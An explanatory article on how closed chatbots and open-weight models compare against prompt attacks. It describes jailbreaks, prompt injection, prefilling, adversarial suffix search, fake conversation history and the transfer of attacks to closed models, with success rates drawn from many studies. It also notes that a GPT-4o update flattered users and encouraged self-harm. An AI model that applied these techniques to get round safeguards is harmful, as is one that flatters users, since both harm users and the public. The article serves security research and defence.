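# How secure closed commercial chatbots are against prompt attacks, compared with open models

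## Where a prompt can attack a closed chatbot and an open model

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok consists of a large language model, which is a program that continues text one small piece at a time, and a company's software around it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The models behind these four products are closed, which means the companies keep the weights on their own computers. Everybody else uses the models through an app or through a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. An open model, short for open-weight model, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Examples are Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. A model can be open even if its training data and code are not public, and this is true of many open models.

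Closed and open models both take instructions in ordinary language, so both are exposed to prompt attacks, which use wording chosen to make a model do something its maker or user did not want. People in the industry disagree about whether keeping a model closed makes these attacks harder. Much depends on what an attacker can reach, which is easiest to see by following one message through a commercial chatbot.

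### The path of a message

Before the user's text reaches the model, the software joins it to the earlier turns of the conversation and to a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of closed models by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists the parts of this combined input that an attack can manipulate. These are the system prompt, which models treat as more trustworthy than a user's words; the message history, where an attacker can plant invented examples of the model having complied before; the user's request; the definitions and results of tools; and any follow-up messages. The provider writes the system prompt in a chat window, but a developer using the API can write their own.

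An input filter may check a request before the model answers it. The filter is usually a classifier, a separate and typically smaller model that can block requests it classifies as dangerous. OpenAI uses one to sort requests to GPT-5 by level of risk. A filter can also redirect a request instead of blocking it. For example, Anthropic passes flagged biology requests from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

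The next place a prompt can attack is the model itself, which its maker has trained to refuse certain requests. That training is part of the model's weights. The model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it, including the answer so far. An answer therefore tends to continue as it began, whether with a refusal or with agreement.

An output filter may screen the answer before the user sees it. OpenAI sometimes holds back a reply while it runs further checks, and the user sees none of the reply if it fails them. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes such checks for ChatGPT, the coding product Codex and the API.

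Many chatbots can also use tools to search the web, read a mailbox or run code. These tools carry out the model's actions, but their output is also added to the model's input, which can then include text written by strangers.

The provider's logs come last. If an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly cross OpenAI's high-risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. Developers can attach an identifier to each of their own users so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking the others. Anthropic likewise lists access controls and offline monitoring alongside its classifiers and the model's safety training.

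The provider of a closed chatbot controls all of these stages except the user's text and whatever the tools fetch from outside. Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware gets the refusal training with the weights, but everything else is optional. They decide whether to write a system prompt and which tools to connect. Developers can release filters along with an open model, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes this as valuable. But anyone who has the model can trivially switch those filters off, and no central party sees how people use it. A company that serves an open model from its own website can add the full set of stages there, but they don't protect the downloadable copy.

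### What counts as a compromise

People call a chatbot compromised when it gives forbidden help, acts against its own user, or reveals something its provider keeps hidden. A defence against one of these may do nothing against another.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards should prevent. These safeguards include the model's refusal training and the filters, monitoring and account bans around it, along with anything else meant to stop harmful use. The attacker is the user, and the harm falls on other people. Some jailbreaks work for only one request, but a universal jailbreak can be reused for most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Timm and colleagues set their own threshold, counting a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of their five domains.

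A chatbot that acts against its user has usually met a prompt injection: instructions hidden in material that it reads, such as a web page or an email, which it then follows. Here the attacker is a third party who may never have touched the chatbot. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The author, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to the way language models work. A database can keep commands apart from the data it stores. A language model has only a run of text and a prediction of what comes next, so nothing in it marks the application as material to judge and the recruiter's request as an order to obey. Developers can train models to favour the order,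 or label the data, and both make attacks harder, but David C doubts that anyone will ever close the gap completely. This holds for open and closed models equally. (Usage is untidy here. Some security writers use "prompt injection" for any crafted prompt, jailbreaks included.)

Attackers who try to extract hidden information are mostly after the system prompt and pieces of the training data. Opinions differ on how much this matters. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its chatbots and does not try to stop Claude from revealing them. An open model has less to extract, because whoever runs it already has the weights and wrote the system prompt, although the training data may still be secret.

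The same products can do badly on one of these counts and well on another. *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested known attacks by hand on 17 chat products as they stood in November 2024. Single-turn attacks, made in one message, produced forbidden help in 21% to 28% of attempts, depending on the subject. Multi-turn attacks, which adapt over several messages, did so in 40% to 55%. This gap overstates the advantage of multi-turn attacks, because Unit 42 chose the two strongest of them but a broad mix of single-turn ones, the best of which beat both. The attacks revealed system prompts in only 1.6% of single-turn attempts and 0.2% of multi-turn ones, and almost never revealed training data.

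Each of these figures is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result as judged by the study's own rule. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat such a rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, a study has to specify what counts as success, which harmful requests it draws on, and what the attacker may know and do. Two studies that specify these differently measure different things, and comparing their rates is like comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate.

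The way of counting matters too. Take an attack that works one time in ten. Over ten independent tries the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-0.1)^{10}\approx 0.65,$$

so a study that scores the best of ten tries will report 65% where a study that scores every try reports 10%, for exactly the same weakness. Judges also make mistakes. When Timm and colleagues checked their automated judges against human labels, the judges had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed ones. A rate from one study of open models and a rate from another study of closed models therefore say very little when set side by side.

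### The model behind the interface and the finished product

A provider often offers the same closed model in two forms, which *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) calls the developer system and the consumer system. Outsiders reach the developer system through the API, and it has the thinnest layer of checks. The consumer system is the chat window that the public uses. It can add further filters, hidden instructions and age checks, and it ties each conversation to an account.

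Steel and two colleagues at McGill University in Montreal ran 420 multi-turn attacks on four companies' products and got the harmful content in full in 145 of them, or 35%. Success rates varied widely by product. Attacks on Gemini succeeded in 62% of runs through the API and 67% in the app, so the app's consumer layer added essentially no protection. Attacks on Meta AI, which the researchers could test only as an app, succeeded in 5% of runs, because a classifier stopped most requests before the model could answer. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, produced the content in only 2% of 60 runs through the API, even without a consumer layer. For ChatGPT, the success rate was 62% through the API and 38% in the app. The drop could be due to extra safeguards in the app or to the different, smaller model that the app mostly served, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations.

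In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared API and web access using sensitive questions and statements rather than attacks. In October 2025, they sent the same 100 items to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both. Using GPT-4o as a judge, they counted 18% of web answers as moderated for each model, compared with 9% of Gemini's API answers and 13% of GPT-5's. A classifier applied to each answer on its own labeled 82% of web answers and 58% of API answers as moderated. Both methods found more moderation on the web, but their percentages differ too much to be reliable.

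Many security tests cover only the API because a program can send thousands of requests through it. Lipphardt and colleagues tried to automate the web pages, failed, and typed the questions in by hand. Unit 42 also worked manually. Timm and colleagues tested only through the APIs. Such results describe a model with the thinner safeguards its provider applies to the API, and the app of the same name may do better or worse.

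Safeguards can differ between one company's APIs. OpenAI's monitoring system for misaligned behaviour can halt some conversations sent through its Responses API but does not cover its Chat Completions API, although other checks apply there. Products with different names can also use the same model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

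### The attack surfaces compared

An attack surface is every place where an attacker can supply input to a system or change it. Attackers can reach both closed and open models through chat text. Those who hold a model's weights can also compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would shift the model's output, and use them to search for an effective prompt where others have to guess. They can write the first words of the model's answer and let it carry on from there, a technique known as prefilling. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) point out in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that open models support prefilling by design.

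Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, can remove the model's refusals. It is possible on some closed models as well as open ones, because some providers sell it as a service. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) shows that attackers can misuse such services even when the provider screens the training data.

The other large difference is whether the developer can withdraw a model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering it but could not recall the copies already downloaded.

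| Attack surface | Closed model at its provider | Open model that someone runs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Any user can try them; filters may check the request and the answer | Any user can try them without limit; only the refusal training resists |
| The model's first words | An attacker can write them only if the interface allows it | An attacker can always write them |
| Gradients and weights | The provider keeps them; outsiders see only answers | Anyone can compute the gradients and alter the weights |
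| Fine-tuning | Possible only where the provider sells it, and the provider can screen the data | Possible for anyone with the hardware, on any data |
| Connected data | Often web pages, email, files and other apps | None until the operator connects some; then the same exposure to prompt injection |
| Logging and bans | The provider can record use, limit it and close accounts | No central record, and no account to close |
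| Repair after release | The provider can patch, roll back or withdraw the model for everyone | The maker can publish a better version; old copies keep working |

"Bridging" here means carrying a prompt attack from an open model to a closed one, or from the chat text to the data and tools behind it. The word is not an established technical term.

### The two opposed arguments

Those who consider closed systems harder to break argue that attackers without access to the weights have to learn from the chatbot's answers alone, and that each attempt may be filtered and logged. The provider has full access to its own models. OpenAI expects this access, its knowledge of its own defences and its large computing power to help it find attacks on its Atlas browser before outsiders do and ship fixes faster. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*,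 Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, says that companies with closed weights can put safeguards in place, but that on an open model those safeguards are "effectively meaningless". Guillaume Princen, who runs Anthropic's international business, told Bloomberg in October 2026 that open models carry more risk "by definition" (Bergen and Mackenzie, *Open-source AI models carry more cybersecurity risks*).

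The contrary argument draws on a principle of cryptography that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883: a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. On this view, secrecy mostly hides weaknesses from the people who would fix them. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued similarly in a July 2026 letter that open models let people find and fix vulnerabilities. Hugging Face, which hosts most open models, adds in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* that closed development creates a single point of failure, because only one vendor can see and fix the code. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's technology chief, doubts that the power to withdraw access achieves much, because it affects only a laboratory's own customers and the attackers people fear most were never customers. In Broadband Breakfast's *Risks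 of Open Source AI Also Exist in Closed Systems* (2025), Mike Linksvayer of the software platform GitHub calls closed AI in some ways the bigger risk because of its "massive distribution". A chatbot with access to its users' mail and files also offers an attacker more than a model without that access. David C says the worst case of a prompt injection is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

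## Attack prompts developed on open models and tried on closed ones

Anyone who has a model's weights can practise attacks on it in private and then try the successful ones on a closed chatbot. An attack transfers if it also works on a model it was not developed on. In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues published the first large demonstration of transfer, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They developed strings of near-nonsense text on small open models and found that the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time.

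### The strings of 2023

Until then most jailbreaks were stories and role-plays that people wrote by hand. Zou and colleagues left the harmful request as it was and had a program search for text to add after it. Because an answer tends to continue as it began, the program only had to make an agreeing first sentence likely. If $x$ is the whole input and $y^*$ is that first sentence, the program tried to make

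$$L(x)=-\log p(y^*\mid x)$$

as small as possible, where $p$ is the probability that the model begins its answer with $y^*$.

There are far too many possible strings to try them all, but a program with access to the weights can use the gradient of $L$ to shortlist replacements that should make agreement more likely, and test only those. The search needed an open model because a closed chatbot's refusal looks much the same whether the attack nearly worked or had no effect.

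To get strings that would work widely, the researchers ran the search on 25 harmful requests and several models at once. Two of the models were versions of Vicuna, an open chatbot trained on ChatGPT's answers. The researchers then tried the strings on closed models with 388 other requests.

| Closed model | Request alone | Best of three short strings | At least one of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
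| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 (behind Bard) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The fourth string was the other three joined together. The last column counts attacks leniently, since one success in four tries is enough, and for PaLM 2 the researchers also accepted any one of eight answers. The paper's text gives higher figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (87.9% and 53.6%) than its results table does, and press and blog accounts repeated the higher ones. One of the researchers reworded the requests that GPT-3.5 still refused, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and got nearly all of them answered.

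Claude 2 resisted the attacks best, but it is unclear why. Anthropic's chat window seemed to filter requests before they reached the model, although its API did not. Vicuna, an open model used to develop the prompts, may also have been a poor stand-in for Claude because it was trained on ChatGPT's responses.

Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the results before publishing them, and expected the exact strings to stop working. But the program could always produce new ones, and they doubted anyone knew how to fix the underlying weakness.

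### Transfer to the closed models of 2025 and 2026

The transfer version of the 2023 method worked poorly on two later OpenAI models when Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested it in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*. It succeeded with 31% of requests on GPT-4.1, which answered 16% of the same requests without any attack. On GPT-5, neither it nor five other earlier methods succeeded with any requests.

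Their own method scored 18.67% on GPT-5 and 46.67% on GPT-4.1. It searches for readable text instead of gibberish and accepts any answer that means agreement, whereas the 2023 search aimed at one fixed sentence. It averaged 99.71% on 26 open models, but the researchers had full access to those models' weights when running the search. The GPT-5 figure is the best of four settings tested on that model. Two of the others gave about 16%, and the last gave 1.67%.

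Lian and colleagues believe that the attack often worked on GPT-5 itself and that a separate filter then blocked the answer. They reached the model through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which adds its own filters. However, the error message they quote indicates that the prompt triggered the filter. If so, GPT-5 may never have begun an answer in those cases, and what it would have written is unknown. The 18.67% is therefore a rate for GPT-5 and Azure's filters together.

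A second experiment found much higher success rates. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) had a small open model write invented conversations in which the assistant had already been helping with the forbidden subject. They tested these on the open gpt-oss-120b, fed the scores back to the small model, and allowed up to 100 attempts per request. They then sent 40 fully successful attacks, unchanged, to five closed models. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 5. A 4 meant nearly complete instructions that a competent person could use after a little more research, and a 5 meant a guide that a novice could follow.

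| Closed model | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 5 | Complete refusals (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 27.5% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 17.5% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 22.5% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% | 5% | 25 |

The fourfold difference in success rates against GPT-5 does not measure how much better this attack is than the one by Lian and colleagues. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues started with 40 attack prompts that had already succeeded, while Lian and colleagues counted every request in their set. The two teams also used different judges. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, the same model on which they developed the attacks, and no people checked its scores. Their attack also requires planting earlier answers under the assistant's name, which an API may allow but an ordinary chat window does not.

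The comparison between companies is more reliable, because all five models received the same 40 attacks and the same judge scored them. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues credit Anthropic's training for the low rates on Claude. They may be right, but they saw only the answers, so they couldn't tell whether the model itself refused or a separate classifier blocked the attack.

### One template on sixteen closed and seven open models

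Some prompts work across many models without anyone first searching for them on an open one. In September 2025 an independent researcher was building a tool that generates examples of misbehaving AI agents, and noticed that its instructions could serve as a universal jailbreak. Adapting them by hand in a chat window took two or three hours. The researcher later tested the resulting template on 23 models, using 179 requests about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. An answer counted as a success only if an automated judge gave it a perfect score. The researcher tested most models twice, once with little or no reasoning before the answer and once with a lot.

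Sixteen of the models were closed, and the template's success rate on them ranged from 0% to 100%. When the models used little or no reasoning, it succeeded on 100% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 96% to Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% to Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16% to Gemini 3.5 Flash and 7% to Grok 4.1 Fast. It never succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 5. The test included no OpenAI models.

Results for the seven open models varied nearly as much. The attacks succeeded 97% to 99% of the time against three DeepSeek models and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. When the models reasoned first, the success rate fell from 99% to 24% for Kimi K2.5, from 20% to zero for its successor, Kimi K3, and from 13% to zero for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. But for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model, reasoning raised the rate from 92% to 99%.

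Openness alone explains little of these results. The open Kimi K3 resisted the attack better than the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a company's newer models usually resisted it better than its older ones. Recent models may have done well partly because the researcher had been reporting this template to companies since September 2025 and some had fixed the vulnerability. A new template could work better against the same models.

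### What predicts transfer

Zou and colleagues suspected that their attack strings worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had learned from GPT-3.5's answers. They proposed testing this by training similar imitations of other closed models and seeing whether attacks on those closed models improve.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran something close to this test on 20 open models. To measure how similar two models are, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that each model represents most similarly internally, and checked how much the two models' lists overlapped. They also sent 10,329 jailbreak prompts to every model ten times each and used a prompt's average score as its strength on that model. The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one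 predicted its success on the other, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer.

They then trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts. This made the two models more similar, and attacks developed on the imitation worked better on the original. If the same holds for closed chatbots, keeping the weights secret protects them only partly, because an attacker could train an imitation on answers that any customer can get. But all the models tested were open, and closed chatbots have filters that an imitation would not reproduce.

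Zou and colleagues found that their attack strings transferred better to closed models during the first half of the search and then worse, even though the loss $L$ on the open models kept falling slowly. The strings had become too closely fitted to the models they were developed on.

Attack prompts may transfer better when the open model they were developed on is harder to break. Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026), in *Less Diverse, Less Safe*, attacked open models set up to write several answers and choose the best, then tried the successful prompts on five closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Prompts from Llama 3.1 8B transferred best, although the attack had worked on that model less than half the time in one of the two set-ups. Prompts from Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, on which the attack almost always worked, transferred worse. The researchers explain this by saying that only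 a strong prompt gets past a resistant model. Even the best prompts succeeded no more than 34% of the time on OpenAI's o3-mini. All five closed models were older ones.

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues saw the same pattern among open models. Attacks developed on gpt-oss-120b succeeded 70% to 72% of the time on two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b. Attacks developed on the smaller models succeeded on gpt-oss-120b 2% and 24% of the time. Angell and colleagues could not have seen such a difference because they averaged the two directions for every pair of models.

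One exception is the method that got through to GPT-5 in tests by Lian and colleagues, which uses Vicuna, one of the easiest models to break, as its practice model. Lian and colleagues argue that Vicuna's wide range of possible answers gives the search more possibilities to explore. Some methods therefore do well with a permissive practice model, even though a resistant one helps others.

The third predictor is the gap in capability between attacker and target. It applies to attacks in which one model writes prompts for another, reads the replies and tries again. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, removed the refusals of 22 open models and used them as attackers. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, with four attack methods and up to 25 tries per request. The targets included closed models from OpenAI,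 Google and Anthropic. They took the models' scores $a$ and $t$ on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and defined the gap as

$$\delta=\log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The attack success rate rises with $\delta$ along an S-shaped curve. On the median curve, an attacker succeeds about 31% of the time against a target of equal capability. An attacker that scores 50% on the test succeeds about 7% of the time against a target that scores 73%, and about 72% of the time when the scores are reversed.

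Four early Llama models resisted attack far better than expected from their capability scores. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to unusually heavy safety training, which can evidently outweigh a gap in capability.

The results of Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues are hard to reconcile with this curve. An open model with only 8 billion weights wrote their attacks, and 70% of these worked on the far more capable GPT-5. Selection probably explains part of the discrepancy, because the small model had up to 100 attempts per request, a much larger model scored them, and only the winners were tried on GPT-5. The curve describes an attacker that works directly on its target and has far fewer tries. Panfilov and colleagues also found that better attack methods let an attacker overcome a wider gap in capability, so the curve will shift as methods improve.

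### Whether open models endanger closed ones

The main argument that open models help people attack closed chatbots is that attackers can practice on them. On gpt-oss-120b, Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues reached a score of 4 or 5 on 40% of requests within ten attempts and on 90% within a hundred. Making a hundred attempts on a closed chatbot would risk a ban, but an attacker can make them on a private copy of an open model and then send the closed chatbot a single message. Open models can also write the attacks, as in the capability-gap experiments. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that companies should retest their existing products whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

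But attackers don't always need an open model. On GPT-4.1, two older methods that learn only from the target's answers scored 41% and 43%, not far below the 47% of the method that Lian and colleagues developed on open models. The hand-written template needed no gradients either. The open practice model did matter against GPT-5, where the older methods scored zero. That model was Vicuna, however, which was released in 2023 and can't be withdrawn, so stopping the release of new open models would not have prevented this attack.

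The danger also depends heavily on which closed system is attacked. The same 40 attacks succeeded about four times as often on GPT-5 as on Claude Opus 4.7, so a provider can do a lot to block attacks developed on other models.

Within days of the 2023 paper, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier predicted that people would use it to argue against open source. In *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, on his blog Schneier on Security, he called this "a terrible argument" and said that what researchers learn by inspecting open systems is essential for hardening closed ones. He also doubted that anyone would ever fully secure language models against such attacks.

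Later evidence partly supports Schneier. Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, describe a "gold rush" of research on both jailbreaking and defence after their paper, though they are not neutral judges of its influence. Their method's success rate fell from 47% on GPT-4 to zero on GPT-5. Open research may explain some of that improvement, but OpenAI also changed its models and filters for its own reasons, and none of these studies separates the causes. Llama 3 8B, one of the four unusually resistant models, is a more direct example. Meta appears to have trained it on attacks so that it would refuse them, which is the kind of hardening Schneier had in mind, but the company's later Llama models lost that advantage.

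Weaknesses are also not always fixed after they are found. The researcher with the template tried to report it to every affected company. Some fixed the problem, others kept releasing vulnerable models, and some had no way to receive reports. A company can improve a closed model after release. Grok 4 was among the easiest models to break in autumn 2025, but in the later test the template worked on only 11% of requests, apparently because Grok's maker had added safeguards. Copies of an old DeepSeek model that people have already downloaded do not receive such fixes. Open research of the kind Schneier defended may therefore help closed chatbots more than the open models used in the research.

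## Supplying the model's first words, on open models and through commercial interfaces

The nonsense strings of 2023 were an indirect way to make a model begin its answer by agreeing. An attacker who can prefill the answer by writing its first words doesn't need to search for such a string. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, but users of a closed model can do it only if the provider's interface accepts a partly written answer.

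### Why the opening matters so much

A language model tends to continue an answer the way it began, even if someone else wrote the beginning. In ordinary writing, an answer that starts by agreeing to a request usually goes on to help, so if an attacker supplies the agreement, the model is likely to go on to help too.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which are the tokens an attacker replaces by supplying the model's first words. They tested versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B without any safety training, which gave harmful answers to 69% and 85% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal, those rates fell to 2% and 1%, close to what safety training achieves.

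Let $x$ be the request, $h$ a harmful answer, $h_1$ its first token and $h_{>1}$ the rest. Then

$$p(h\mid x)=p(h_1\mid x)\,p(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1).$$

Training can bring the whole product close to zero by shrinking $p(h_1\mid x)$ alone. An attacker who writes $h_1$ removes that factor, and the probability of the rest may be as high as it was before safety training. Ordinary training seldom lowers that remaining probability. Human-written example refusals refuse from the first word. By the time trainers score the model's own answers, it has learned to open with a refusal, so it hardly ever produces the harmful beginnings they would penalise.

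The chat version of Llama 2 7B almost never gave harmful answers to plain requests. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, it gave harmful answers 42% of the time, and with 40 tokens the rate rose to 57%. Qi and colleagues then trained it further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal partway through, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve its general abilities. Those rates dropped to between 3% and 5%, and the quality of its ordinary answers barely changed. The success rate of the 2023 search method also fell, from 66% to 19% on one set of requests, which fits the idea that both attacks exploit the same weakness.

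### Results on open models

Many models newer than Llama 2 have the same problem. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) tested three small open models on 100 harmful requests. A short program turned each request into the opening of a reply that agrees to help, in three slightly different wordings. Another open model judged the answers.

| Open model | Best single wording | At least one of three wordings |
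|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 90% |
| Gemma 7B | 21% | 22% |

These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The first version, from January 2026, gave about 95% for Qwen3-8B and the same 77% for Llama. (It also used "sockpuppetting" for the plain attack. The revised version keeps that word for a combination of prefilling and gradient search.)

Of the three models, Qwen3-8B seemed the least likely to comply with the plain requests, yet it complied most often when the first words of its answer were supplied. A model's refusal rate in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist this attack. A change of formatting alone raised the attack's success rate on Qwen3-8B from 61% to 98%. Gemma often started to agree and then broke off to refuse, sometimes in the middle of an incoherent passage. Qi and colleagues had trained Llama 2 to do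 this, but Dotsinski and Eustratiadis could not say for certain why Gemma did it.

The attack also takes little computing time. All the prefilling runs took about seven hours on one data-centre chip, while the 2023 search took about 64 hours for 100 requests and did little better than asking directly on Llama and Gemma. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis caution that their version of the search performed worse than most published versions.

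In February 2026 Struppek and colleagues published a much larger test, covering 50 open models from six developers. They used 179 requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 23 styles of opening with five variants each, for 115 attempts per request. An attempt counted as a success only if both automated judges rated the answer as strong practical help. For comparison, they also sent every request 115 times without an opening.

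The researchers report two success rates for each model. One is for the single best style, with five tries per request, and the other counts a request as answered if any of the 115 attempts worked. The best style succeeded on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% of requests to DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss-120b. Counting all 115 attempts, nearly all the recent models came close to 100%, about as high as copies whose weights had been altered to remove refusals. Some of this success came from repetition, since DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 83% of the requests when the researchers asked 115 times without supplying an opening.

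Larger models generally resisted no better than smaller ones, but some recent reasoning models were more resistant. Qwen3-Next Thinking withstood all 115 attempts on a quarter of the requests. The most successful standard style of opening worked on only about a third of requests, though openings tailored to that model worked on 84%. On gpt-oss-120b, openings placed in the model's reasoning succeeded on 25% of requests, while openings that skipped the reasoning and started the answer succeeded on at least 99%. Skipping the reasoning lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the style. A tailored opening avoided most of that loss and still succeeded on 92% of the harmful requests.

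On several models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, the harmful material appeared almost entirely in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal. Struppek and colleagues counted such cases as successes because the reasoning already contained organised instructions. That is fair for an open model, since whoever runs it can read the reasoning. A commercial service that hides the reasoning would have shown its user only the refusal. The requests were mostly general questions, and nobody checked whether the answers were factually correct.

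### Trend Micro's test through commercial interfaces

Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, reported in April 2026 on a test of 11 closed and open models from four providers, though the results table lists only ten. The test used 14 variants of the attack to try to make the models write malicious code or reveal their system prompts. Some variants supplied only the start of the model's reply, while others also added fake earlier messages in which the model had agreed to cooperate.

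| Model | Weights | Where it ran | Successes in 420 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | Google Vertex AI | 66 (15.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | Google Vertex AI | 35 (8.3%) |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | Trend Micro's own servers | 14 (3.3%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | Open | Trend Micro's own servers | 13 (3.1%) |
| GPT-4o | Closed | Microsoft Azure | 6 (1.4%) |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | Open | Trend Micro's own servers | 3 (0.7%) |
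| GPT-4o mini | Closed | Microsoft Azure | 2 (0.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | Google Vertex AI | Interface rejected the opening |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Amazon Bedrock | Interface rejected the opening |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | Amazon Bedrock | Interface rejected the opening |

It would be a mistake to set the 15.7% for Gemini beside the 98% for Qwen3-8B and conclude that closed models resist prefilling much better. Much of the gap could come from the way of counting. Suppose that one of the 14 variants worked on every request and the other 13 never did. Trend Micro's rule would give

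$$\frac{1}{14}\approx 7\%,$$

while both of the rules that Struppek and colleagues used would give 100%. Within Trend Micro's own test, where the rule was the same for every model, the three open models scored lower than Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.

The tasks also differed. Struppek and colleagues asked about weapons, while the code that Do prints as a success against Gemini is a one-line script that opens a message box, a standard harmless demonstration of a web security flaw. Do's article also gives no success rate for the same requests without a supplied opening, so it is unclear how many of the successes needed one.

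The low figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini may not measure prefilling. An interface can accept a message under the assistant's name and still have the model start a new answer after it. A contributor to the OpenAI developer forum thread *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message* says that OpenAI does not allow a model to continue such a message. Azure, a separate service, may work the same way. In the successful GPT-4o attack that Do prints, the supplied opening is an unfinished fragment of structured text, and the model starts a new one instead of completing it. If this is typical, the 0.5% for GPT-4o mini shows little about how the model would behave if its own answer had begun with agreement.

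### Blocking the attack at the interface

OpenAI deliberately leaves prefilling out of its API. In another forum thread, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, an OpenAI employee wrote that the feature would be very useful to developers but that "it gets around some of our policy/safety training". Developers like prefilling because it lets them control the format of an answer, for example by making a translation start without an introduction.

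Ted Sanders of OpenAI urged Anthropic to switch the feature off too, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. He hoped all the major providers would do so, and feared they would give up on the idea if some kept offering the feature. A reply defended Anthropic's choice, saying that its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter requests and answers, were thought to withstand the attack. This defence makes some sense, because a filter that reads the whole answer can block it however it began. That also weakens the argument of Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, who expect ordinary filters to help little because the attack works through the model's own output.

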